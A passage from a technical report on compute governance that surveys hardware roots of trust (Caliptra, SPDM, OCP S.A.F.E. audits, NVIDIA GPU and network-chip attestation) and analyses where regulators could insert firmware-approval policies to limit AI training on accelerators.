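Work on recovery continues in 2026. At OCP's October summit, engineers from NVIDIA, AMD, Arm, Microsoft and Oracle are due to discuss recovery over USB as part of a common management interface for AI servers, according to the programme CHIPS Alliance published.

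### Certificates from operators and tenants

The Open Compute Project's draft Device Identity Provisioning specification gives several reasons why operators want to certify devices themselves, alongside the vendor. An operator with hardware from ten vendors can check every report against its own top key instead of ten vendor keys. Its own certificates also protect it if someone later steals a vendor's signing key and uses it to certify fake chips, because the operator's verifiers accept only chips that the operator has certified. The operator still has to trust the vendor when it certifies a device.

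To issue a certificate, the operator needs a request that contains the device's public key. SPDM has a message for this, but the device signs the request only with the key being certified. That signature proves that someone holds the key, but not that the key belongs to a particular chip. The draft therefore puts the request inside an evidence token, which the device signs with an attestation key that the operator can already verify. The token also contains a nonce and a list of the inputs to the new key, such as the owner's fuses or the first mutable code.

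A revocation list matters because a certificate can implicitly approve firmware. Suppose a tenant renting a Caliptra-based accelerator certifies the FMC alias key while the chip is running first-stage code $f$. If the operator changes the code to $f'$, the chip derives a different key, which the tenant's certificate no longer matches. If the operator goes back to $f$, the chip derives the old key again and the certificate works again. To withdraw approval of $f$ permanently, the tenant needs a revocation list, which the draft leaves out.

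A device can hold certificates from several parties at once, so a regulator could in principle be one of them. CHIPS Alliance has already added support for the new request to Caliptra's MCU firmware, but the specification's sections on discovering a device's keys, installing the certificate and confidential computing still contain "TODO" notes.

### The S.A.F.E. audit programme

A matching hash shows that a chip loaded the firmware its vendor released, but it doesn't show the quality of that firmware. S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), which OCP launched in 2023, is meant to assess that quality. The vendor hires a reviewer from OCP's approved list. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) explains the process from the perspective of NCC Group, one of the approved reviewers.

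The review starts with a threat model, a description of who might attack the device and how. The vendor supplies one or the reviewer writes it. The review then has up to three scopes, each building on the one before:

- *Scope 1* looks for flaws that could compromise a single component, for example in the way its firmware handles commands.
- *Scope 2* examines how components interact and which of them trust each other.
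- *Scope 3* covers physical attacks. In one recent case, reviewers disturbed a device's main chip in an attempt to get past its secure boot, and quickly showed that such attacks were plausible.

The reviewer gives the vendor a detailed, confidential report and tests the fixes. If the vendor asks, the reviewer also produces a *short-form report*. According to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026), the reviewer digitally signs this report for cloud providers and OCP. The vendor can claim S.A.F.E. endorsement once the report is in OCP's public repository.

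Endorsement means that a review took place under the common framework. The review has no pass or fail result, and a published report can list problems that are still open. The vendor decides whether to publish anything, so the lack of a report could mean that nobody reviewed the product or that the vendor disliked the results. A reviewer's main leverage is the right to withhold the short-form report if the vendor hasn't supplied enough information.

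The short-form report identifies the reviewed firmware by its hash, according to a repost of *Securing Hardware and Firmware Supply Chains*. If a reviewer has examined firmware $P$, a verifier that finds its hash $H(P)$ in an accelerator's token can look up the matching report. If the vendor then changes one line and releases $P_2$, the hash changes and the report no longer applies. The vendor can submit the changes for a follow-up review, which is shorter because it concentrates on them.

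Reviewers read source code, but the hash is of the compiled image, so someone has to confirm that the image was built from that source. Keysight's *OCP SAFE Security Evaluation* says that vendors typically provide their build files along with the source, which should make this check possible. It also says that the short-form report is moving to a format that makes it easier for computers to validate large numbers of reports.

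A single hash for a whole image is inconvenient when the image contains many separate packages. Engineers from Microsoft and KonaSense are due to present an alternative at the October summit. They propose listing each package in a public log that nobody can rewrite, measuring the packages individually, and combining the results into one value at boot. A verifier could then check one package without a new reference value for everything else.

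### NCC Group's audit of Caliptra

Microsoft hired NCC Group to review Caliptra under S.A.F.E. in August and September 2023. The review covered version 0.9, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023), and took place a few months before the 1.0 release. According to *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023), two consultants spent 30 person-days on the ROM, the first mutable code and the runtime firmware. The circuit design was outside the scope, but they looked briefly at the part that checks elliptic-curve signatures.

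They reported 26 findings. None was critical, two were high-risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational. The two high-risk findings affected the functions that matter most to a verifier:

- *Firmware checks.* Caliptra shared a hashing circuit with the rest of the SoC. By interfering with it at the right moment, a malicious SoC could have made Caliptra verify a clean firmware image and then run a malicious one.
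- *Attestation keys.* The DICE Protection Environment (DPE), which signs reports, keeps measurements in a branching tree. A change in one branch could alter the signing key in another. A chip could then have sent a certificate for one key with a signature from a different key, and failed attestation although its firmware was genuine.

The developers responded quickly. After retesting in October, Kisliakov and colleagues wrote that all the findings had correct fixes, but their table marks 25 as fixed and one, an informational finding about how the DPE handles errors, as "Risk Accepted".

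The reviewers were positive about Caliptra's use of Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and found only one minor memory flaw. But Rust lets programmers switch off its protections in blocks marked "unsafe". Caliptra had hundreds of these blocks, too many to check in the time available, so the reviewers focused on those an attacker could most easily reach. They also had to use an outdated DPE specification because the current draft was private.

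Two of Kisliakov and colleagues' recommendations concern the design itself. In version 0.9, another controller on the SoC delivered Caliptra's firmware, and Caliptra had no way to measure that controller. They concluded that the controller, rather than Caliptra, was the real starting point for the chip's measurements. Passive mode has a similar gap, because the SoC's boot code can send Caliptra false hashes. They also recommended hardware sensors to detect attacks that disturb the chip with voltage or timing glitches. Caliptra's software defences make each attempt less likely to succeed, but an attacker with the chip in hand can keep trying.

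### Audits of the newer code

Caliptra changed a great deal after this audit, including the addition of subsystem mode in version 2.0. Public statements about audits of the 2.x code are less specific than NCC Group's report. CHIPS Alliance (2025) planned to have the MCU software reviewed under S.A.F.E. and to support FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules. Microsoft mentions reviews by S.A.F.E. providers and formal verification by outside firms, but names no report. In May 2026, Caspia Technologies (2026) announced that it had audited Caliptra's circuit design. The announcement promotes Caspia's own analysis tool, so it is weak evidence without the full results.

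Chip makers also need an audit of their own products before they can use the Caliptra name. Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness* says that many chip makers combine this trademark audit with a S.A.F.E. review. If a S.A.F.E. review of the finished chip covered the vendor's own boot code and wiring, it would be more useful to a regulator than another review of the shared code.

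OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* records a medium-severity flaw in subsystem mode. An attacker who already controlled the MCU's firmware could use it to run altered Caliptra firmware while attestation still reported the approved hash. NCC Group couldn't have caught the flaw in 2023 because subsystem mode didn't exist yet.

### Reviewed code and approved use

Suppose a vendor submits a version of $P$ with no power cap. The reviewers look for ways to attack the device, and a missing cap isn't one, so their short-form report may list no issues. A verifier can confirm that an accelerator is running exactly this reviewed firmware, but the accelerator will still draw as much power as the hardware allows. An audit of the firmware also doesn't cover the programs that users submit later, so a chip with flawless firmware can take part in a training run that a regulator has forbidden.

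Every S.A.F.E. review starts with a threat model, so a regulator could require one in which the owner tries to remove the cap. The reviewers would then look for ways around the cap, and the hash in their report would identify firmware they had tested for such weaknesses. The regulator would still have to decide which findings disqualify the firmware, because S.A.F.E. sets no pass mark. It would also need a legal right to see the detailed report, which otherwise goes only to the vendor.

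## What AI accelerators support today

Caliptra's backers have published much about its design but very little about which products contain it. SPDM is easier to find in shipping hardware. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs and network chips use it to report which firmware they are running, but they rely on NVIDIA's own roots of trust. The network chips use a 2020 version of SPDM.

### Which chips contain Caliptra

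*Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon* (Shah, 2024), published when Caliptra 1.0 came out, reported that the first chips containing it would reach the market in 2026. Google said it was building Caliptra into its own chips and working with suppliers to get it into CPUs, GPUs, network processors and storage drives. It didn't name any chips, so we can't tell from its statement whether any particular Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's AI accelerator, contains Caliptra. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, claims "broad adoption" since version 1.0 but doesn't name any products, including Microsoft's Maia accelerator.

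NVIDIA and AMD are founders too, and according to CHIPS Alliance the four founding companies decide who may use the Caliptra trademark. NVIDIA and AMD don't seem to have said publicly whether their newest chips, including NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform and AMD's EPYC Venice server processors, contain Caliptra. Intel was not among the companies developing Caliptra in 2024. It is a member of CHIPS Alliance, which also hosts other projects, and an Intel engineer is due to join a panel on Caliptra and related tools in October 2026. Membership shows that a company is interested in Caliptra, but not that its chips contain it.

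The lack of announcements is weak evidence that the chips lack Caliptra, since the open-source licence lets a company build it in without telling anyone. A regulator would still need a public statement or an inspection before relying on Caliptra in these chips.

Axiado does name a product, a server security chip called the Trusted Control/Compute Unit (TCU). Caliptra measures the firmware of the TCU's security engine before that firmware runs. The TCU protects the server around an accelerator, so it doesn't give the accelerator a root of trust.

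Caliptra 1.0 came out in February 2024, about two years before the chips Shah expected in 2026. Those chips would probably contain a 1.x version, which works only in passive mode. Caliptra 2.0 added subsystem mode in April 2025. If it also takes about two years to reach chips, the first ones with subsystem mode would appear in 2027.

### Other makers' own designs

AMD describes a firmware TPM in its EPYC server processors that stores keys and provides attestation. The *2026 Intel Platform Security Report* (Intel, 2026) promotes TDX Connect, which extends the protection of a confidential virtual machine to attached devices. Both are features of the server's processor, so they don't show what an AMD Instinct or Intel Gaudi accelerator in the same server can report about its own firmware.

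The evidence from China is mostly about using foreign designs. Alibaba Cloud offers confidential virtual machines with a GPU that sets up an encrypted channel over SPDM and produces an attestation report. The GPU is presumably NVIDIA's, because Alibaba Cloud's guide mentions a firewall for NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* lists Futurewei (Huawei's American research company) and the Shanghai chip designer VeriSilicon among the core members of CHIPS Alliance, but membership doesn't mean that either works on Caliptra. None of this shows which root of trust a Chinese accelerator such as Huawei's Ascend uses.

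NVIDIA publishes much more. *GPU remote attestation with Intel Trust Authority* (Intel, 2026) describes how its H100 and B200 GPUs attest, and NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* is the main source for network hardware. NVIDIA announced the H100 in March 2022, seven months before even the draft of Caliptra, so the H100 can't contain a finished Caliptra core. Caliptra 1.0 almost certainly came too late for the B200, which was nearly ready by then and was announced a month later, in March 2024.

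In March 2026, NVIDIA said that the seven chips in its newer Vera Rubin platform were in full production and would ship in the second half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026). Shipments began in August, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026). According to VentureBeat, a Vera Rubin rack encrypts every link among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, but a customer can't determine from this which root of trust is inside each chip.

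| Product | Status in October 2026 | Root of trust and reporting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and B200 GPUs | Shipping | NVIDIA's own; SPDM | Intel |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin GPUs | Shipping | No public statement on Caliptra | VentureBeat, HotHardware |
| NVIDIA NVLink 6 switch, ConnectX-9 | In production | NVIDIA's own; SPDM 1.1 | NVIDIA, Tom's Hardware |
| NVIDIA ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, BlueField-3 | Shipping | NVIDIA's own; SPDM 1.1 | NVIDIA |
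| AMD EPYC processors | Shipping | AMD's firmware TPM | AMD |
| Intel processors with TDX Connect | Announced | Intel's own | Intel |
| Google's own chips | Integration announced; no chip named | Caliptra | Shah |
| Microsoft's own chips | No product named | General claim of Caliptra adoption | Bryankel |
| Axiado TCU (server security chip) | Announced | Caliptra | Axiado |

### How an NVIDIA GPU attests

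Suppose a customer has rented a confidential virtual machine with a B200 and wants to check the GPU before sending it a valuable model. NVIDIA calls attestation the "gatekeeper" for this kind of use. The check goes like this:

1. *Nonce.* The customer's software, or a verifying service, chooses a fresh 32-byte random number.
2. *SPDM report.* The software passes the nonce to the GPU's driver, which asks the GPU for its measurements over SPDM. The GPU signs them together with the nonce.
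3. *Device certificate.* The driver also fetches the GPU's certificate chain. The verifier follows the chain to NVIDIA's top key and asks NVIDIA's revocation service whether NVIDIA has withdrawn any of the certificates. It also checks that the firmware hash in the certificate matches the report.
4. *Signature.* The verifier uses the certified key to check the signature on the report, and confirms that the report contains the right nonce.
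5. *Reference measurements.* The verifier downloads two signed files from NVIDIA. One has the expected values for the firmware in the GPU's flash memory, called the VBIOS, and the other has those for the firmware that comes with the driver.
6. *Comparison.* For each index $i$ that the files cover, the verifier checks that the reported measurement $m_i$ equals the expected value $r_i$. Each index may be active in only one of the two files, since otherwise it could have two conflicting expected values.

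According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the verifier can be NVIDIA's cloud service, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), or software that the customer runs. The cloud service returns a signed token. These are some of the fields in it, as defined in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, with values from the sample that Intel published for a Blackwell GPU:

| Field | Sample value |
|---|---|
| Overall result | True |
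| Nonce matches | True |
| Status of the GPU's certificate | Valid until the end of the year 9999 |
| Measurements match the reference values | Success |
| Secure boot | On |
| Debug facilities | Disabled |
| Driver version | 590.48.01 |
| VBIOS version | 97.00.D9.00.35 |

The token also identifies each GPU by a unique number. An optional field in the newest format can list identifiers for a GPU's connections to NVLink switches, which might help someone outside the data centre check how the GPUs are wired together.

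### Who runs the verifying service

NVIDIA makes the GPU, certifies its key, publishes the expected measurements and runs the cloud service that compares the GPU's measurements with them. It recommends this arrangement and labels verification by this service "Most Secure" in *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*.

Customers can use another verifier, but they still depend on NVIDIA. Intel's Trust Authority service can check a server's processor and its GPUs in one request. Intel verifies the processor's evidence itself and by default forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service, NRAS. It then checks the certificate on NVIDIA's response and includes that response in its own token. If NRAS is unavailable, the customer gets no token. Intel can also compare the GPU's evidence with reference values locally, but it still fetches those values and the certificate status from NVIDIA.

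A regulator could run a verifier in the same way, choosing its own nonces and keeping its own records. To judge the firmware independently, the regulator would need to inspect the source code and compute the expected hashes itself.

Intel accepts at most eight GPUs per request, so checking 10,000 GPUs once would take 1,250 requests. Its tool for C programs also requires every GPU in the server to be a supported model with confidential computing switched on, and a single unsupported GPU causes an error. An operator who trains its own models on its own hardware may have no reason to use confidential computing, so a rule that relied on this method would have to require it.

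### What the GPU's measurements cover

Despite the name "driver measurements", NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the driver on the host computer. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported changing that driver and still passing attestation. According to the answer, the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. The thread doesn't show whether the person who answered works for NVIDIA, but the answer fits the user's experiment.

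To check the driver, a customer therefore also has to measure the virtual machine, using the CPU's attestation. This matters because the driver handles the keys for the encrypted channel to the GPU. It would also matter to a regulator if the driver enforced a limit on the GPU, because the owner could remove the limit and the GPU would still pass attestation.

The reference files don't cover users' programs either, so a GPU gives the same measurements whether it is training a large model or predicting the weather.

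Genuine old firmware can also pass, because the verifier checks it against the reference file for the version that the GPU reports. When a contributor to the IETF wiki queried NVIDIA's public list in April 2025, it still included reference values for driver 535.104.05, a 2023 release. A customer who wants to exclude old versions has to set a minimum and check the version number in the token against it. NVIDIA can also exclude a version by revoking the certificate behind its reference file. These certificates also expire, in October and December 2027 in Intel's sample, so the GPU's own identity remains valid after the approval of its firmware ends.

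Suppose an owner replaces a GPU's power-management firmware with an altered image. Attestation would fail if that firmware is among the components that NVIDIA measures. But the token gives only one overall result for the comparison and doesn't list the components it covers, so a regulator would have to ask NVIDIA which measurement index covers the power-management firmware.

### Network chips and SPDM 1.1

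Large training runs need thousands of GPUs to exchange data, so the chips that connect them are a natural place to enforce a limit on cluster size or link speed. The NVLink 6 switch connects GPUs within a Vera Rubin rack, and ConnectX-9 network cards connect servers to each other. Version 5.0 of NVIDIA's networking guide, dated March 2026, lists SPDM 1.1 for both, as well as for ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and the BlueField-3 network processor. SPDM 1.1 was almost six years old by then, and DMTF had released version 1.4 ten months earlier.

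NVIDIA supports the SPDM commands for reading certificates, issuing challenges and fetching signed measurements, which are enough for basic attestation. A chip limited to SPDM 1.1 doesn't meet the Open Compute Project's attestation profile and can't send event notices. The listed chips sign only with a conventional elliptic-curve algorithm.

The standard product lacks even some features of version 1.1. The command list has no key exchange, and according to NVIDIA's *Secure Messages using SPDM*, customers have to request support for encrypted SPDM messages.

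ConnectX-9 is otherwise quite advanced. Its certificates follow DICE, the same standard as Caliptra's. NVIDIA installs a device certificate at the factory, and at each boot the card creates two more, which contain hashes of its hardware configuration, first changeable code and runtime firmware. The last key in the chain signs the measurements. Customers can also install their own certificate chains in spare slots.

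The card reports 20 measurements, according to NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, a later edition of the guide. They include hashes of the firmware and its configuration, the security version numbers (SVNs), and a record of whether anyone has used a debug token since the last reset. Debug tokens unlock special functions for engineers. NVIDIA's reference values are for a card on which no token has been used since the last reset, so a card that has run debug firmware in that time won't match them. The NVLink 6 switch has an almost identical list. If NVIDIA stored a link-speed limit in the measured configuration, changing the limit would change a hash, but the list doesn't show which settings the configuration contains.

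Older systems depend more on separate security chips. The switch tray of a GB200 rack, from the generation before Vera Rubin, has an external root of trust next to each of several components, including the NVLink switches. These chips measure the firmware images in flash memory and report the measurements over SPDM 1.1. A TPM covers the operating system's boot code. The tray's management controller collects the SPDM reports and passes them to an outside verifier, which can supply its own nonce but needs a login from the operator.

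NVIDIA's products also differ in their attestation formats. In April 2025, ConnectX-7 was the only product on NVIDIA's public list with reference values in CoRIM, the format that OCP has adopted; the GPUs used an older format. BlueField-3's certificates follow an early draft of the DICE rules, and NVIDIA acknowledges that they put the firmware hash in a field reserved for something else. A verifier written for the final rules could misread them. A regulator checking a whole data centre would need separate code for such cases even if every chip came from NVIDIA.

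### What firmware can add to installed chips

Caliptra has to be in a chip's design before manufacture, so nobody can add it to an accelerator that was built without it. Bryankel puts the complete Caliptra subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates. An operator who buys accelerators with Caliptra in 2027 will still own older ones without it.

Firmware updates can still improve what an installed chip reports. ConnectX-7 is the clearest example. A firmware release documented by NVIDIA (2023) let a server's management controller read the card's identity over SPDM, but the commands for challenges and measurements didn't work yet and returned a "not ready" message. NVIDIA now lists ConnectX-7 as supporting both commands, and by April 2025 it was publishing reference values for a later firmware release. Owners could therefore move from checking a card's certificates to checking its firmware without buying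 a new card.

According to the same release notes, the feature works only on secure cards that already have production certificates. An update could add the SPDM messages to a card without a certified key, but a verifier would have no reason to trust the card's responses.

ConnectX-9 shows a smaller improvement. Index 18 of its measurement list was an unused placeholder in version 1.2.0, but in version 1.3.0 it contains the lowest SVNs that the card will accept. A verifier can now see whether the card would accept older firmware, as well as which version it is running. NVIDIA also describes how the list changes under SPDM 1.2 and later, which suggests that support for those SPDM versions is available or on its way.

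| Improvement | Possible through firmware? |
|---|---|
| New SPDM commands | Yes, if the chip has a certified key |
| More measurements | Yes, for anything the firmware can read |
| A newer SPDM version | Often, if the chip has enough memory and processing power |
| A factory-fused secret or unchangeable boot code | No |
| Circuitry that keeps firmware from starting until it is approved | No |

Suppose a data centre has 8,000 older accelerators with certified keys, 1,000 older ones without them, and 1,000 new ones with Caliptra in subsystem mode. A firmware update could let the first 8,000 produce signed, fresh measurements, but the maker would have to write it and the operator would have to install it. A regulator would need physical inspections or other evidence for the 1,000 without certified keys. Only the 1,000 new accelerators could use Caliptra to block unapproved firmware, and the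 strength of that block would depend on how the maker had connected Caliptra to the rest of the chip.

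## Where a governance policy could be inserted

A regulator could insert a rule about accelerators at three points in a system built on Caliptra, SPDM and OCP specifications. It could set the policy of the verifier that checks attestation reports, take part in signing the firmware that a chip will start, or have the vendor add a policy program to the firmware of the MCU, the controller that runs the vendor's platform code. Each of these can support a rule about firmware. A rule about training runs is much harder to support, because users' programs reach the accelerator after the firmware checks are over.

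### Five requirements

To bind an owner who would rather ignore the rule, the mechanism has to meet five requirements:

1. *Outside approval.* Nothing counts as approved until the governing party agrees, even if the vendor and the owner both want it.
2. *Refusal.* An unapproved item doesn't run. A report that it ran isn't enough.
3. *Coverage.* The check applies to the thing the rule is about. A rule about training needs a check on workloads.
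4. *Update and revocation.* The governing party can approve new items and withdraw old approvals, and a withdrawal takes effect even if the owner does nothing.
5. *Proof.* An outsider can confirm that the policy is in force on a particular chip without relying on the owner's word.

A cloud operator protecting its own servers can manage with less, since it decides what to approve and installs the updates it wants.

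The two invented policies can serve as tests. The *firmware rule* is the treaty body's list of three firmware images that limit link speed, and the *training rule* is the regulator's ban on unlicensed training runs on more than 10,000 accelerators.

### The verifier's policy

To apply the firmware rule, the treaty body could run its own verifier and check every accelerator's reports against a list of the three approved hashes. It could withdraw an approval by deleting that hash from the list. The change would take effect with the next report, and no chip would need to be modified.

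However, attestation restricts an accelerator only if someone withholds something it needs. The treaty body has nothing to withhold from an owner that controls its own data centre, network and power supply. It could fine the owner, which might deter a violation but wouldn't stop a job that is already running.

### The signing of firmware

The governing party could work through one of Caliptra's two signers, the vendor and the owner, or try to become a third.

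A governance policy could be inserted where the vendor signs firmware. Vendors usually keep signing keys in hardware security modules, hardened devices that sign on request without revealing the key. CHIPS Alliance already recommends creating the vendor's hash-based LMS keys in several modules at different locations. A module could require approval from both the vendor and the governing party before it signs. The chip would receive an ordinary vendor signature, so its ROM could stay the same.

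This arrangement has to cover every key the chip accepts. Caliptra's fuses can commit a chip to four conventional vendor keys, and a vendor that shared control of only one could sign with another. The governing party would need joint control of all four, or proof that any it did not jointly control had been revoked. A signature also does not show that the second approval took place, so an outsider would have to inspect the modules to confirm it.

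The governing party could instead share control of the vendor's separate key for SoC manifests. The vendor would then keep sole control of Caliptra's own firmware. But the vendor endorses the manifest key with its main key, and could endorse a different manifest key later.

A governing party could insert a policy through the owner's key. If the owner fuses hold the hash of a key that this party controls, Caliptra won't start its own firmware without the party's signature. This would suit a trustee that formally owns the accelerators and leases them to their users. The trustee would also take on the owner's routine work of testing releases and signing updates. The vendor's boot code would have to prevent anyone from installing a different owner key without the trustee's consent.

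A policy could also be inserted through a third signing role, but only in future chips, because a new signer needs new ROM code. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a general procedure for approval by $k$ of $n$ parties. The device hashes the update, ignores signatures from unknown or repeated signers, counts the valid ones, and accepts the update once the count reaches $k$.

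Suppose the three signers are the vendor, the owner and a regulator. With $k = 2$, the vendor and the owner could together install firmware that the regulator had rejected. With $k = 3$, the regulator has a veto, but so does the owner, who could block a stricter version. A better rule for this purpose would require signatures from the regulator and at least one of the other two. The vendor and the regulator could then approve an update without the owner's signature, though someone would still have to get the owner to install it.

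### A policy program in MCU firmware

The vendor writes the code that runs on the MCU, so it could put the procedure for counting signatures in a policy program there without changing Caliptra's ROM. When a new power-management image arrived, the program would check for the governing party's signature on the image's hash. If it found one, it would pass the image to Caliptra for the usual checks. The program could also keep a list of withdrawn hashes, or hold the accelerator at a low clock speed until it received a licence. SPDM's new authorization messages could carry the governing party's approval.

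In subsystem mode, Caliptra itself hashes the MCU's firmware before the MCU starts, so an attestation report is good proof of whether the chip loaded the version with the policy program.

The program stays in the firmware only as long as the signers want it there. If the vendor and the owner signed a version without it, the chip would start normally and report a different hash. The strongest design for the firmware rule therefore combines all three points. Joint control of the vendor's keys keeps the policy program in the firmware, the program applies the treaty body's decisions, and an outside verifier checks that the program is there.

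| Insertion point | Outside approval | Refusal | Coverage | Update and revocation | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's policy | Yes | Only if someone withholds something | Measured firmware | Applies from the next report | Signed report |
| Vendor's key | With joint control of every vendor key | Where hardware waits for Caliptra | Signed firmware | Owner can decline an update | Doesn't show the second approval |
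| Owner's key | If the governing party holds it | Same | Same | Someone must still install updates | Report includes the owner's key hash |
| Third signer | Yes, with a suitable signing rule | Same | Same | Same | Possible with a new report field |
| Policy program in the MCU | While the signers keep the program | Can block firmware or slow the chip | Firmware, and any readings from other controllers | Flexible, if the program demands fresh licences | Report includes the firmware's hash |

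### How many withdrawals a chip allows

A governing party that relies on signatures has a limited number of chances to withdraw them, because each withdrawal uses up a step of the fuse counter for the manifest's security version number (SVN). In the fuse map that CHIPS Alliance publishes, this counter has 128 bits, which allow 128 one-way steps. At a rate of $r$ steps a year, the counter lasts

$$T = \frac{128}{r} \text{ years}$$

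| Withdrawals | Steps per year | Time until the counter is full |
|---|---|---|
| One a month | 12 | 10.7 years |
| One a week | 52 | 2.5 years |
| One a day | 365 | About four months |

Whether this is enough depends on how long the accelerator stays useful for frontier development. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that this period ends 2.7 to 3.9 years after the accelerator's successor is launched. Monthly withdrawals would easily last that long, but weekly withdrawals would run out before the chip was obsolete.

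Only withdrawals use up steps, because the governing party can approve a new image in a manifest with the current SVN. One step can exclude any number of older manifests, so the governing party could save up several withdrawals and apply them together, but flawed firmware would then stay usable for longer.

The figure of 128 could change, because CHIPS Alliance has marked the fuse map as needing an update for Caliptra 2.0 and subsystem mode. Another fuse field sets a maximum SVN for manifests. A vendor that set it to 64 would halve the times in the table.

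A more serious problem is that an owner can leave the counter unchanged by never installing the new manifest. Meeting the fourth requirement therefore takes something that expires, such as a licence.

### The argument in three premises

The case for using approved firmware to control AI training rests on three premises:

1. The chip can block unapproved firmware.
2. The approval can include a governing party.
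3. Approved firmware can limit workloads.

If all three are true, a governing party can limit workloads by deciding which firmware to approve.

The *first premise* is true for a chip in subsystem mode whose controllers all wait for Caliptra's GO signal. No chip maker seems to have named an accelerator that works this way, but NVIDIA's GPUs already have secure boot under NVIDIA's own rules.

The *second premise* is also technically sound, since shared control of a vendor's key needs no change to the chip. One objection is that a second approval could delay urgent repairs. If a vendor had a patch ready the day after a flaw became public and the governing party took two weeks to review it, every affected accelerator would stay vulnerable for those two weeks. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring different numbers of signatures for different kinds of update. A small change to a parameter within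 a fixed range could then need fewer approvals than a new program. Vendors and owners may still refuse to share control, but that is a question about their interests.

The third premise is the weakest because it combines a true claim with an unsupported one. Firmware can limit what all workloads have in common, such as power, link speed or running time. But the training rule needs firmware to tell a forbidden workload from a permitted one, and nothing in Caliptra, SPDM or OCP's requirements supports the claim that it can.

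CHIPS Alliance limits Caliptra to the *control plane*, the operations that start and manage a system. According to the specification, Caliptra's services are "useful to power on a system or start a task", and it doesn't have to support any capability on the *data path*, which carries users' data at full speed. Even its general cryptographic services aren't meant for high performance.

Petrie and Aarne put the capacity of a modern network card at 100 gigabytes per second. Caliptra exchanges data with the rest of the chip through a mailbox of 128 kibibytes. Network traffic at full capacity would fill that mailbox about 760,000 times a second.

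### A forbidden job on a perfectly attested chip

Suppose a company owns 16,000 accelerators, each with Caliptra in subsystem mode and every controller wired to wait for approval. A regulator has approved all the firmware. The company has no licence for large training runs but starts one anyway.

1. At power-on, all the firmware passes Caliptra's checks and starts.
2. The regulator sends each accelerator a fresh random number and receives 16,000 valid reports. Every hash is on the approved list, and every debug port is closed.
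3. The company's engineers start the job. Software on the host computers compiles the kernels, and the driver sends them to the accelerators along with the training data.
4. The accelerators' approved firmware distributes the kernels, as it would for any customer.
5. Each accelerator computes how the model's weights should change, exchanges results with the others, and repeats the process with new data.
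6. Halfway through, the regulator asks for new reports. The signatures are new, but the measurements are the same because nobody has changed any firmware.

No check has failed, because the kernels loaded after boot and the manifest lists only firmware. Each report also describes only one chip, so the regulator can't determine from the reports whether the 16,000 accelerators are working on one job or two hundred.

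Adding kernels to the manifest wouldn't help much. Users keep writing new ones, but the main difficulty is that many legitimate programs also multiply matrices, so even a complete list of approved kernels wouldn't identify a forbidden job. Petrie and Aarne point out that each accelerator in a distributed job, viewed in isolation, may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. The job is forbidden because of its sequence of operations and the number of chips involved, and a kernel's hash contains neither.

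A chip could measure workloads as well as firmware. Caliptra has spare registers to which software on the chip can add hashes, so trusted code could record each program before it ran. Petrie and Aarne describe similar work by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, which use protected environments in processors to keep a credible record of how a developer trained a model. Such a record can support an honest developer's claims about training, but it doesn't stop a developer from running a different job without the recording software.

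### What approved firmware can limit

The regulator could instead approve only firmware that limits the hardware for every user. For instance, if the firmware capped the speed of links between servers, a job spread over 16,000 accelerators might become impractically slow. The firmware wouldn't need to detect training, because the cap would apply to every program.

Such limits also affect permitted work. A weather model that needs fast links would slow down too, while a forbidden job that needs little communication might be unaffected. They suit the firmware rule, where a treaty body has already accepted that trade-off, but are a poor fit for the training rule, which allows the same job to anyone with a licence.

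A cap on cluster size is closer to the training rule. Petrie and Aarne describe a procedure in which accelerators encrypt everything they send to one another. Before a job starts, the operator declares which devices will communicate. A trusted processor at each device requests permission from an outside governance service, which returns an approval certificate and the public keys of the permitted partners. Each device then encrypts its temporary key so that only those partners can read it. Other accelerators can't decrypt the data, so they can't join the job.

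This procedure requires encryption at full link speed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's NVLink connections would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, or less with dedicated circuits. The procedure also limits only the number of accelerators connected at once, so a company could split a large training run into several smaller ones and run them one after another.

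### FlexHEG and its guarantee processor

A *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG, is a proposed system for checking the workloads themselves. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes placing a secure processor between the accelerator and everything outside it. This processor could read, block or encrypt information entering or leaving the accelerator. Its firmware would contain the rules, and a quorum of authorised parties would have to sign every update. A protective enclosure would guard the accelerator and the processor against physical tampering.

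In their later study, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned, Petrie and Aarne call this component the *guarantee processor* and compare several places to put it.

*In existing firmware.* The vendor could add a policy by reprogramming processors already in the accelerator. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processor cores on each GPU. Some of them form the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the driver and has access to the whole GPU, including the memory controllers. So although Caliptra can't observe a workload, other firmware on the same chip probably can. But only the vendor can sign this firmware, and outsiders can't easily confirm what a proprietary chip does with it.

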